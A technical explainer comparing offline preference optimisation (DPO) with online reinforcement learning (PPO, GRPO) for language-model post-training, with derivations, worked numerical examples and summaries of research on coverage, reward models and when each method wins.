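# Offline Preference Optimisation and Online Reinforcement Learning: Choosing Between Them and Combining Them

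## How offline and online preference training work

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining does not by itself produce a model that answers questions well, so developers follow it with further stages, called post-training. Much of post-training uses two families of methods. In offline preference optimisation, developers train the model on a fixed dataset in which each prompt comes with one answer that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. The model writes no new answers during training. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the model writes new answers throughout training, a scorer rates them, and each update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

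The standard offline method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Two widely used online algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Developers choose between offline and online methods based on quality, cost and stability, or combine them. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes how recent systems increasingly chain several kinds of post-training together. One such chain runs the offline method first to try to give the online method a better starting model.

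### Answers, comparisons and scores

A language model writes one token at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a complete answer $y$ is the product of those token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_3\mid x,y_1,y_2)\cdots$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_1,y_2,y_3$ are the first tokens of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before the $t$-th. The letter $\pi$ is the symbol in reinforcement learning for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Zhao and colleagues treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the language model as the policy. A rollout is a complete answer that the model generates during training. Because a long answer has a tiny probability,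 the calculations use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over tokens.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good answers and train the model to imitate them by raising the log-probability of each token. SFT requires somebody to write those answers. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier, and the comparison also provides information about what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes the usual way of collecting comparisons. The SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. The preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ form a preference pair.

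Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and a comparison gives only an ordering. A reward model bridges the gap. It is a model that developers train on comparisons so that it outputs a score $r(x,y)$ for any single answer. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

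Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. This is an ordinary classification problem, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Developers commonly build the reward model from the language model itself, replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number.

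Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change them. The formula is also an idealisation. Swamy and colleagues note that it is not a reasonable assumption for data pooled from many raters, as large datasets have to be, though they adopt it for most of their own analysis.

For some tasks, a program can compute a verifiable reward by automatically checking a response, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 to a response containing the correct final answer and 0 to any other. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a checking tool that recognises 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the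 same number. They also dropped proof questions, which answer-matching cannot mark, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. For open-ended requests from a log of ChatGPT conversations, which have no reference answers, they used a reward model instead.

Both kinds of score can be used in offline and online training. An online algorithm can use the scores directly, and a developer can turn them into preference pairs for DPO by pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

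### The shared objective

Both families, in their textbook form, aim for high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually as SFT left it. Written out, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

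The first term is the expected reward of answers that the model itself writes. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the model's own answers, of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. The constant $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty.

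Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those in its training data, so if the model being trained produces very different answers, it can get high scores for poor text. Second, the penalty keeps answers varied. Without it, the model may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

The concern about an inaccurate reward model largely disappears when the score comes from a rule, so Liu and colleagues set $\beta=0$ for mathematics. This also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use. Such a run no longer strictly shares an objective with DPO, which is undefined at $\beta=0$ because it divides by $\beta$, as the derivation below shows.

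### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues start from the shared objective and eliminate the reward model by algebra. Take a single prompt and write the KL term out as an average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

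Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability. The product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ is never negative, but it does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum makes it a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

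The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on $\pi$, so only the KL term changes with $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The optimum multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential in the reward, then rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The optimum gives the better answer a probability of about 73% with $\beta=1$, 88% with $\beta=0.5$, and more than 99.99% with $\beta=0.1$.

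Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. The useful move is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences. Putting the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel:

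$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Every remaining term is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training and adjusts that model until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

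$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The loss has the same form as the loss for fitting a reward model, but replaces the score with the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. In the two-answer example with $\beta=1$, the answers' log-ratios under the optimal policy differ by 1, the same as the original gap in reward.

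Each gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$. The weight is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks towards zero as it ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin. This weighting proved necessary. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without it, the model degenerated, in some cases into repeating a single word.

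DPO training starts with the model equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred answer then rises by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper, the margin is $0.1\times 5=0.5$, the predicted preference is 62% and the loss is 0.47. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer by 6. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between these two changes, so it can improve even as the preferred answer becomes less likely.

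In practice, developers collect preference pairs, ideally written by the SFT model that will serve as the reference, and minimise the loss. If the pairs come from another model that is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers alone, so that it resembles the source of the data.

### One online update, step by step

Online RL optimises the shared objective by sampling answers from the model. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the algorithm can't differentiate the reward through the sampling step, so it has to estimate from samples how to change the parameters. This estimate is the policy gradient. For each sampled answer, the algorithm takes the direction in parameter space that would make the answer more probable and multiplies it by the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. It then averages the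 results across samples. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, which is the simpler algorithm to follow because it estimates the expected reward from the other answers to the same prompt. One update goes as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt.
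2. A reward model or an automatic check scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score. The result is the advantage $A_i=r_i-\bar r$, and every token in answer $i$ receives the same value.
4. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it in answers with negative ones, within a limit on how far each token may move.

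Suppose the prompt is a maths problem, the group has four answers, and the checker returns 1, 0, 0, 1. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, so the update favours the two correct answers over the two wrong ones. Because advantages are relative to the group mean, a correct answer gets a smaller advantage when most of the group is also correct.

If all four answers score 1, the mean is also 1 and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all four answers score 0. In both cases, the computation used to generate the answers yields no information about which to favour. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the only remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, if the run has one.

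Such silent groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, its $G$ answers are all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$ (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). For a group of eight, that is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5 but about 66% when $p$ is 0.05. Using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

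The limit in step 4 comes from PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, well before its use on language models. They wanted to take several optimisation steps on each batch of samples, since sampling is expensive, and found that doing so without a limit often produced destructively large changes. Their remedy tracks the ratio between each token's probability now and its probability when the model wrote the answer:

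$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad \text{maximise}\;\;\min\big(\rho_t A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Suppose a token had probability 0.30 and $\varepsilon=0.2$. If the token belongs to a correct answer, the objective rises until its probability reaches 0.36 and is flat beyond that, so this token contributes no gradient for raising it further. If it belongs to a wrong answer, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 0.24. If the probability has already moved the wrong way, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, so the update can still correct it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO scored 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no limit.

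Every ratio is 1 before the first step on a batch, so the clip has no effect until the optimiser reuses rollouts. Shao and colleagues report making only one update after each round of sampling, with 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

### Two divisions in the original GRPO

The worked example gets advantages of ±0.5 by subtracting only the mean, as Lanchantin and colleagues do. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For scores of 1, 0, 0, 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become ±1. The original version also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, and both divisions change what the model learns.

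Dividing by length spreads an answer's reward or penalty over its tokens. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this explains part of the growth in answer length that others had taken as a sign of emerging reasoning. They removed both divisions, called the result Dr. GRPO, and used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Wrong answers became substantially shorter without a loss in reasoning performance. They also found the length division in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they checked, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

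The effect of the standard deviation is easier to misread. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that it gives very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the individual answers. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the correct one gets an advantage of about 2.6, against 1 in a group that splits four and four. But the lopsided group still produces a smaller update overall. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards with $k$ correct answers out of $G$, the GRPO update for a prompt is exactly

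$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that makes the correct answers more probable and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation itself. It is 0.33 for one correct answer in eight and 0.5 for an even split. Without the division the factor becomes its square, 0.11 against 0.25. The lopsided group thus carries 66% of the weight of the even one under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Both versions learn most from evenly split groups; they disagree about how steeply to discount the rest. Whether extra weight on hard problems is a bias or a benefit depends on what the developer wants from the run.

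### How PPO's critic differs

PPO trains a second network, the value model or critic, alongside the policy, so it does not need a group of answers. The critic predicts from the text so far how much reward the answer will eventually earn. The advantage compares what happened with that prediction, so different tokens in one answer can receive different credit. If a promising solution goes wrong in its last line, a good critic could let PPO penalise mainly that line, whereas GRPO would give every token in the solution the same negative advantage.

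Shao and colleagues point out that it is difficult to train a critic to be accurate at every token, because a reward model usually scores only the end of an answer. The critic is also typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a similar amount of memory and computation. GRPO needs no critic but relies entirely on comparing answers within the group, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run it with far more answers per prompt as a result. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty out of the advantages by adding it to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward at each token.

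### The loss and the source of the answers are separate choices

DPO and GRPO are losses, formulas that turn compared or scored answers into an update. The choice of loss is separate from the choice of where the answers come from, so DPO isn't necessarily offline and GRPO isn't necessarily online.

Lanchantin and colleagues distinguish offline from online training by one parameter, $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the copy of the model that writes the answers. Training is offline when $s=\infty$, because the copy never changes, and online when $s=1$, because the newest version of the model writes every answer. Anything in between is semi-online. They trained with the DPO loss at $s=1$, 5, 10, 100 and $\infty$.

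| | Copy never refreshed ($s=\infty$) | Copy refreshed every $s$ steps | Copy always current ($s=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | Standard DPO | Semi-online DPO | Online DPO |
| Policy-gradient loss | Outside what PPO and GRPO are for | PPO with a few updates per batch | GRPO in most implementations |

Online DPO is much like GRPO until the final step. The current model generates several answers and a scorer grades them. With a verifier, the procedure then pairs a random correct answer with a random wrong one; with a reward model, it pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If a verifier gives four answers the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the first answer might be paired with the third. If all four are correct or all are wrong, no pair can be formed and the prompt drops out, as in GRPO. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths training, roughly half of the prompts in each batch dropped out this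 way.

The DPO and GRPO losses are more similar than their derivations suggest. While the model still equals its reference, DPO gives every pair the same weight, and averaging its update over all the correct–wrong pairs in a group gives a multiple of $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$, which is also the direction of the GRPO update. Later in training, DPO reduces a pair's weight as the model's implicit reward comes to rank the pair correctly, whereas GRPO sets the weight by the share of correct answers in the latest group.

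This independence is greater for DPO than for policy-gradient methods. The DPO loss accepts pairs from any source, including answers by a different model. A policy gradient is estimated for the current model, and the ratio $\rho_t$ can correct for only a modest difference between that model and the one that wrote the answers. PPO implementations therefore tend to sample new answers after a few updates. The correction has even less theoretical support in GRPO, because its usual justification assumes an advantage for each token and GRPO has only one for the whole answer. Lanchantin and colleagues kept their GRPO runs strictly at $s=1$ for this reason. DPO is more flexible, but no theorem guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

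Answers are on-policy if the current version of the model generated them, and off-policy if they came from an older version or another model. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this from whether training is offline or online, which depends on whether the data stays fixed or keeps arriving. For example, DPO on a fixed dataset is offline whichever model generated the data. Data from the SFT model is on-policy at the first training step and becomes more off-policy as the model changes, while data from another model is off-policy from the start.

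### The claim that the two methods share an optimum

DPO's derivation starts from the same objective as online RL, which suggests that the two should arrive at the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues make that claim and support it with an argument about which rewards DPO can represent. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. They also have the same optimal policy, because $Z(x)$ absorbs the extra amount. The paper proves that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Writing the reward as a log-ratio therefore doesn't limit the preferences DPO can represent compared with a separate reward model.

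Swamy and colleagues state the equivalence more formally. In their account, DPO fits a policy to the comparisons in one move, while the online route fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then finds the policy that is best for it. Under the right conditions both routes arrive at the same policy, regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible answers. Between them, the two papers rely on these conditions:

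- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The reference model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, and $\beta$ is above zero.
- The policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions.
- The optimal policy is one that the language model can actually represent (the technical term is realisability).
- Both routes solve their optimisation problems exactly.

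These assumptions do not all hold in practice, and how badly they fail depends on the task and the data. If they did all hold, a developer with a good set of comparisons would have no reason to train online, because sampling new answers during training would add cost without improving quality.

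## When a fixed set of comparisons can be enough

A dataset can fail to meet the conditions for a shared optimum without any sign of this in the DPO loss, for example, when a prompt has three possible answers.

### An answer nobody judged

Call the answers a, b and c. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Labellers have compared only a with b, and they chose a nine times in ten. Training might produce either of these policies:

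| | a | b | c | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Moderate policy | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Drifted policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Both policies make a nine times as likely as b, so they have the same DPO loss. With $\beta=1$, both fit the labellers' choices perfectly, and more comparisons of a with b could not distinguish them. But the drifted policy puts 90% of its probability on an answer that nobody has judged.

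Sampling from the drifted policy exposes the problem, because nine in ten of its answers are c, and each one adds $\log(0.90/0.20)=1.50$ to the estimate of the KL divergence. The dataset contains only a and b, so evaluating the policy on it shows that both have become less likely than they were under the reference model, but not where the lost probability went. Online RL computes its penalty on the model's own answers, so it penalises c as soon as the model starts to write it more often.

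The penalty gives only partial protection, because a reward model trained on a and b has to extrapolate to score c. With $\beta=1$, online RL would make c ten times as likely as a, as in the drifted policy, only if the reward model scored c 3.0 points higher than a. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.3 points would be enough.

The example adapts one in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's version, the reference model never writes c, and the dataset holds a single comparison, in which a beats b. Any policy that never writes b minimises the DPO loss, even one that writes c 90% of the time. The KL penalty rules that policy out. Xu and colleagues proved that every policy reachable by fitting a reward model and running PPO also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached that way. They also trained small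 networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers. For one answer missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated missing answers too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the answers in a dataset represent those the trained model might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used it to separate offline methods from the two-stage route, which fits a reward model to the comparisons and then runs online RL against it. They assume that the reference model wrote the compared answers, and they ask how much more likely a policy $\pi$ could make any answer:

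$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Global coverage means a single constant $C$ works for every policy. Under local coverage, the constant only has to work for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for the two-stage route.

The proof that DPO can fail also uses three answers, and the reference model never produces the third, c. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for a and b are each too low by a small amount $e$. Their probabilities are then multiplied by $\exp(-e/\beta)$, and the missing probability goes to c. With $\beta=0.1$ and $e=0.01$, c gets 9.5%. Because the reference probability of c is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value under the shared objective is minus infinity. A real language model gives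 every answer some probability, so the penalty is large but finite.

The two-stage route has a guarantee because its policy can move only a limited distance from the reference model. The argument requires every score to lie between $-R$ and $R$, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising the scores. The reference model then has a reward of at least $-R$ and no penalty, so the policy that maximises the objective must achieve at least $-R$ after its penalty. Its reward is at most $R$, so its penalty is at most $2R$ and its KL divergence at most $2R/\beta$. Within that distance, local coverage limits how much the reward model's average error can grow when the answers come from the new policy instead of the reference model. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward is a log-ratio that can take any value.

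These are worst-case guarantees, and the global one is unachievable in practice. Global coverage has to allow for a policy that always writes one particular answer, so $C$ is at least one divided by that answer's reference probability. For a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half, that is more than $10^{30}$. The constant for local coverage can also be very large, since a modest KL divergence still allows a few answers to become far more likely. DPO can still work despite this. Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO improved their model on every maths benchmark they used, though online training improved it much more.

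Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, raise another doubt, which is whether DPO would ever arrive at the terrible policy that Song and colleagues show can fit the data. Training starts from the reference model, and what happens to c depends on how the network's shared parameters link it to a and b. That link can even help, as in Song and colleagues' example where DPO correctly moves probability towards the best answer although the dataset doesn't contain it.

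Coverage can also change during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new pairs and a judge labels them according to the true preference probabilities. Each round brings the model closer to the target policy, which makes the next round's answers more informative. To get within an error of $\varepsilon$, this method needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Any method limited to the starting model's answers needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore roughly doubles the total number of comparisons needed with fresh answers, and multiplies it by 100 in the worst case without them.

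The theorem applies to a simplified class of policies, and few developers have such a reliable judge throughout training. Kim and colleagues also show that two rounds are enough if the developer chooses the most informative pairs of answers to compare, and that the guarantee then no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the target. A developer who can't collect labels repeatedly may therefore still gain a lot by carefully planning which answers to compare.

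### Why a reward model can help without new information

In Kim and colleagues' setting, online training has an advantage because the judge keeps supplying new information. The usual two-stage method gets none, because its reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO would use, and every score it gives during training derives from them. By the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about where the data came from. The two-stage method should therefore at best match DPO, and Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why it often does better.

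They first checked that the gap was real. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to write summaries, and used the DPO loss for both the offline and online versions so that a difference between algorithms could not cause the gap. The offline version trained on human comparisons. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model of the same architecture ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same hyperparameters. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was higher by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, and this difference persisted as the researchers reduced the amount of preference data.

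They then went through five possible explanations and found evidence against each as the whole story:

- Answers from the current model may be valuable in themselves. But the reward model that labels them has learned only from the original comparisons, so the labels contain no new human judgements.
- Offline training may fail to keep the model near its reference, as coverage theory suggests. Yet the gap appeared with the same regulariser on both sides, and adding a KL penalty on the model's own samples, as Song and colleagues' hybrid algorithm HyPO does, does not fully close it.
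- Extra samples may make the optimisation easier even if they are redundant, much as extra filled squares make a sudoku easier. Nearly tripling the number of online training examples barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models may be better at using broad data. Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from the SFT model's answers alone, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of online training still improved the offline DPO model.
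- Reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar answers. They did, but they also predicted held-out comparisons of the familiar kind better, and unfamiliarity cannot explain that.

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than writing one. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while choosing a route requires knowing the best direction in every cell. Generating text with a language model is difficult for the same reason, because the right first token depends on everything that could follow.

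On this account, the reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data. Online RL then only has to search policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies. Online RL's advantage should disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the best policy directly. Its steady lead in the summarisation experiments suggests that the dataset had far too few comparisons for that.

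The account also predicts that online training will stop helping when writing is no harder than judging, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, and the online round added only about 1 percentage point of win rate. They then returned to longer summaries but scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. A model has to know the reference summary to judge by this score, and if it knows the reference, it can copy it out. The online round brought no improvement in this test, though an extra pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

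### A rival explanation

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge part of this account. The implicit reward in a DPO-trained model often ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model with the same architecture and data. One proposed reason is that the DPO model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this explanation on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The DPO-trained model could not write a single valid cycle, yet its implicit reward distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, against 98.0% for the separate reward model.

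They also prove that, in general, an implicit reward can put every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while the chance of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With a margin equal to $\beta$, a model that succeeded once in a billion attempts would still succeed fewer than three times in a billion.

Razin and colleagues instead blame sensitivity to exact wording. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which paraphrases tend to share. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models were more robust when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. When the subject changed from general chat to maths or code, the implicit rewards did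 as well or better.

The two explanations are hard to separate with the existing experiments. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a model that relies on them should have no disadvantage under that metric, and two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase. Both results therefore fit Razin and colleagues' explanation as well as Swamy and colleagues'. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment rules out one simple version of the generation–verification argument by showing that a model can learn to judge through DPO without learning to write. But it gives little reason to stop after DPO on such a task, because the resulting model was an excellent judge that could not produce an answer.

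A task that is easy to judge in principle still needs a judge that is good in practice, and how capable that judge must be evidently depends on the task. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training a 32-billion-parameter judge improved its accuracy by 10% and helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned from its scores. The same training barely improved a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and brought the model no further gain. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation task, by contrast, small reward models picked the best of several summaries about as well as large ones.

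### When a model is too limited to represent the optimum

Even with perfect coverage and unlimited comparisons, DPO may not find the best available policy. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then learns the closest reward the model can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

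In their example, three answers are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the starting model gives each a probability of one third. The model has one adjustable parameter, and raising it makes the 2-point answer more likely and the 3-point answer less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the 2-point and 1-point answers. The 2-point answer usually wins, so DPO raises the parameter. With $\beta=2$, the probabilities of the 3-, 2- and 1-point answers end up at about 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.88. Online RL with the correct rewards would lower the parameter.

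A reward model can also be too limited, in which case the two-stage route suffers. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, call the resulting pattern a dichotomy. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, they prove the following:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both routes reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
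| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage route is at least as good | Either can win |

Generating fresh pairs for DPO does not always help if the policy is the weak part. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can then remain worse than the two-stage route, even with a carefully designed sampling method. If both parts are weak in the same way, the two-stage route and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both. Gopalan and colleagues note that an earlier counterexample by Shi and colleagues relies on a symmetric reward for which DPO leaves the model where it started, and they give their own example to show that DPO can make the model worse.

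Shi and colleagues tested the pattern on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last part. As the theory predicts, the two-stage route did better with the weak policy, and DPO did better with the weak reward model. Their DPO runs in this test were online, so the result bears mainly on whether to fit a separate reward model, and less on whether to keep the data fixed. Policy size had a similar effect in *Aletheia* (2026), which trained larger models to judge code. GRPO still led offline DPO at 14 billion parameters, but by under 7 points, compared with 23 at 1.5 billion.

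With limited data, the two-stage route may have an advantage even when both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues analyse a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, whereas DPO's can shrink no faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are roughly $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. DPO needs more data because it has to learn how each token affects the value of everything after it, which depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as the simple reward.

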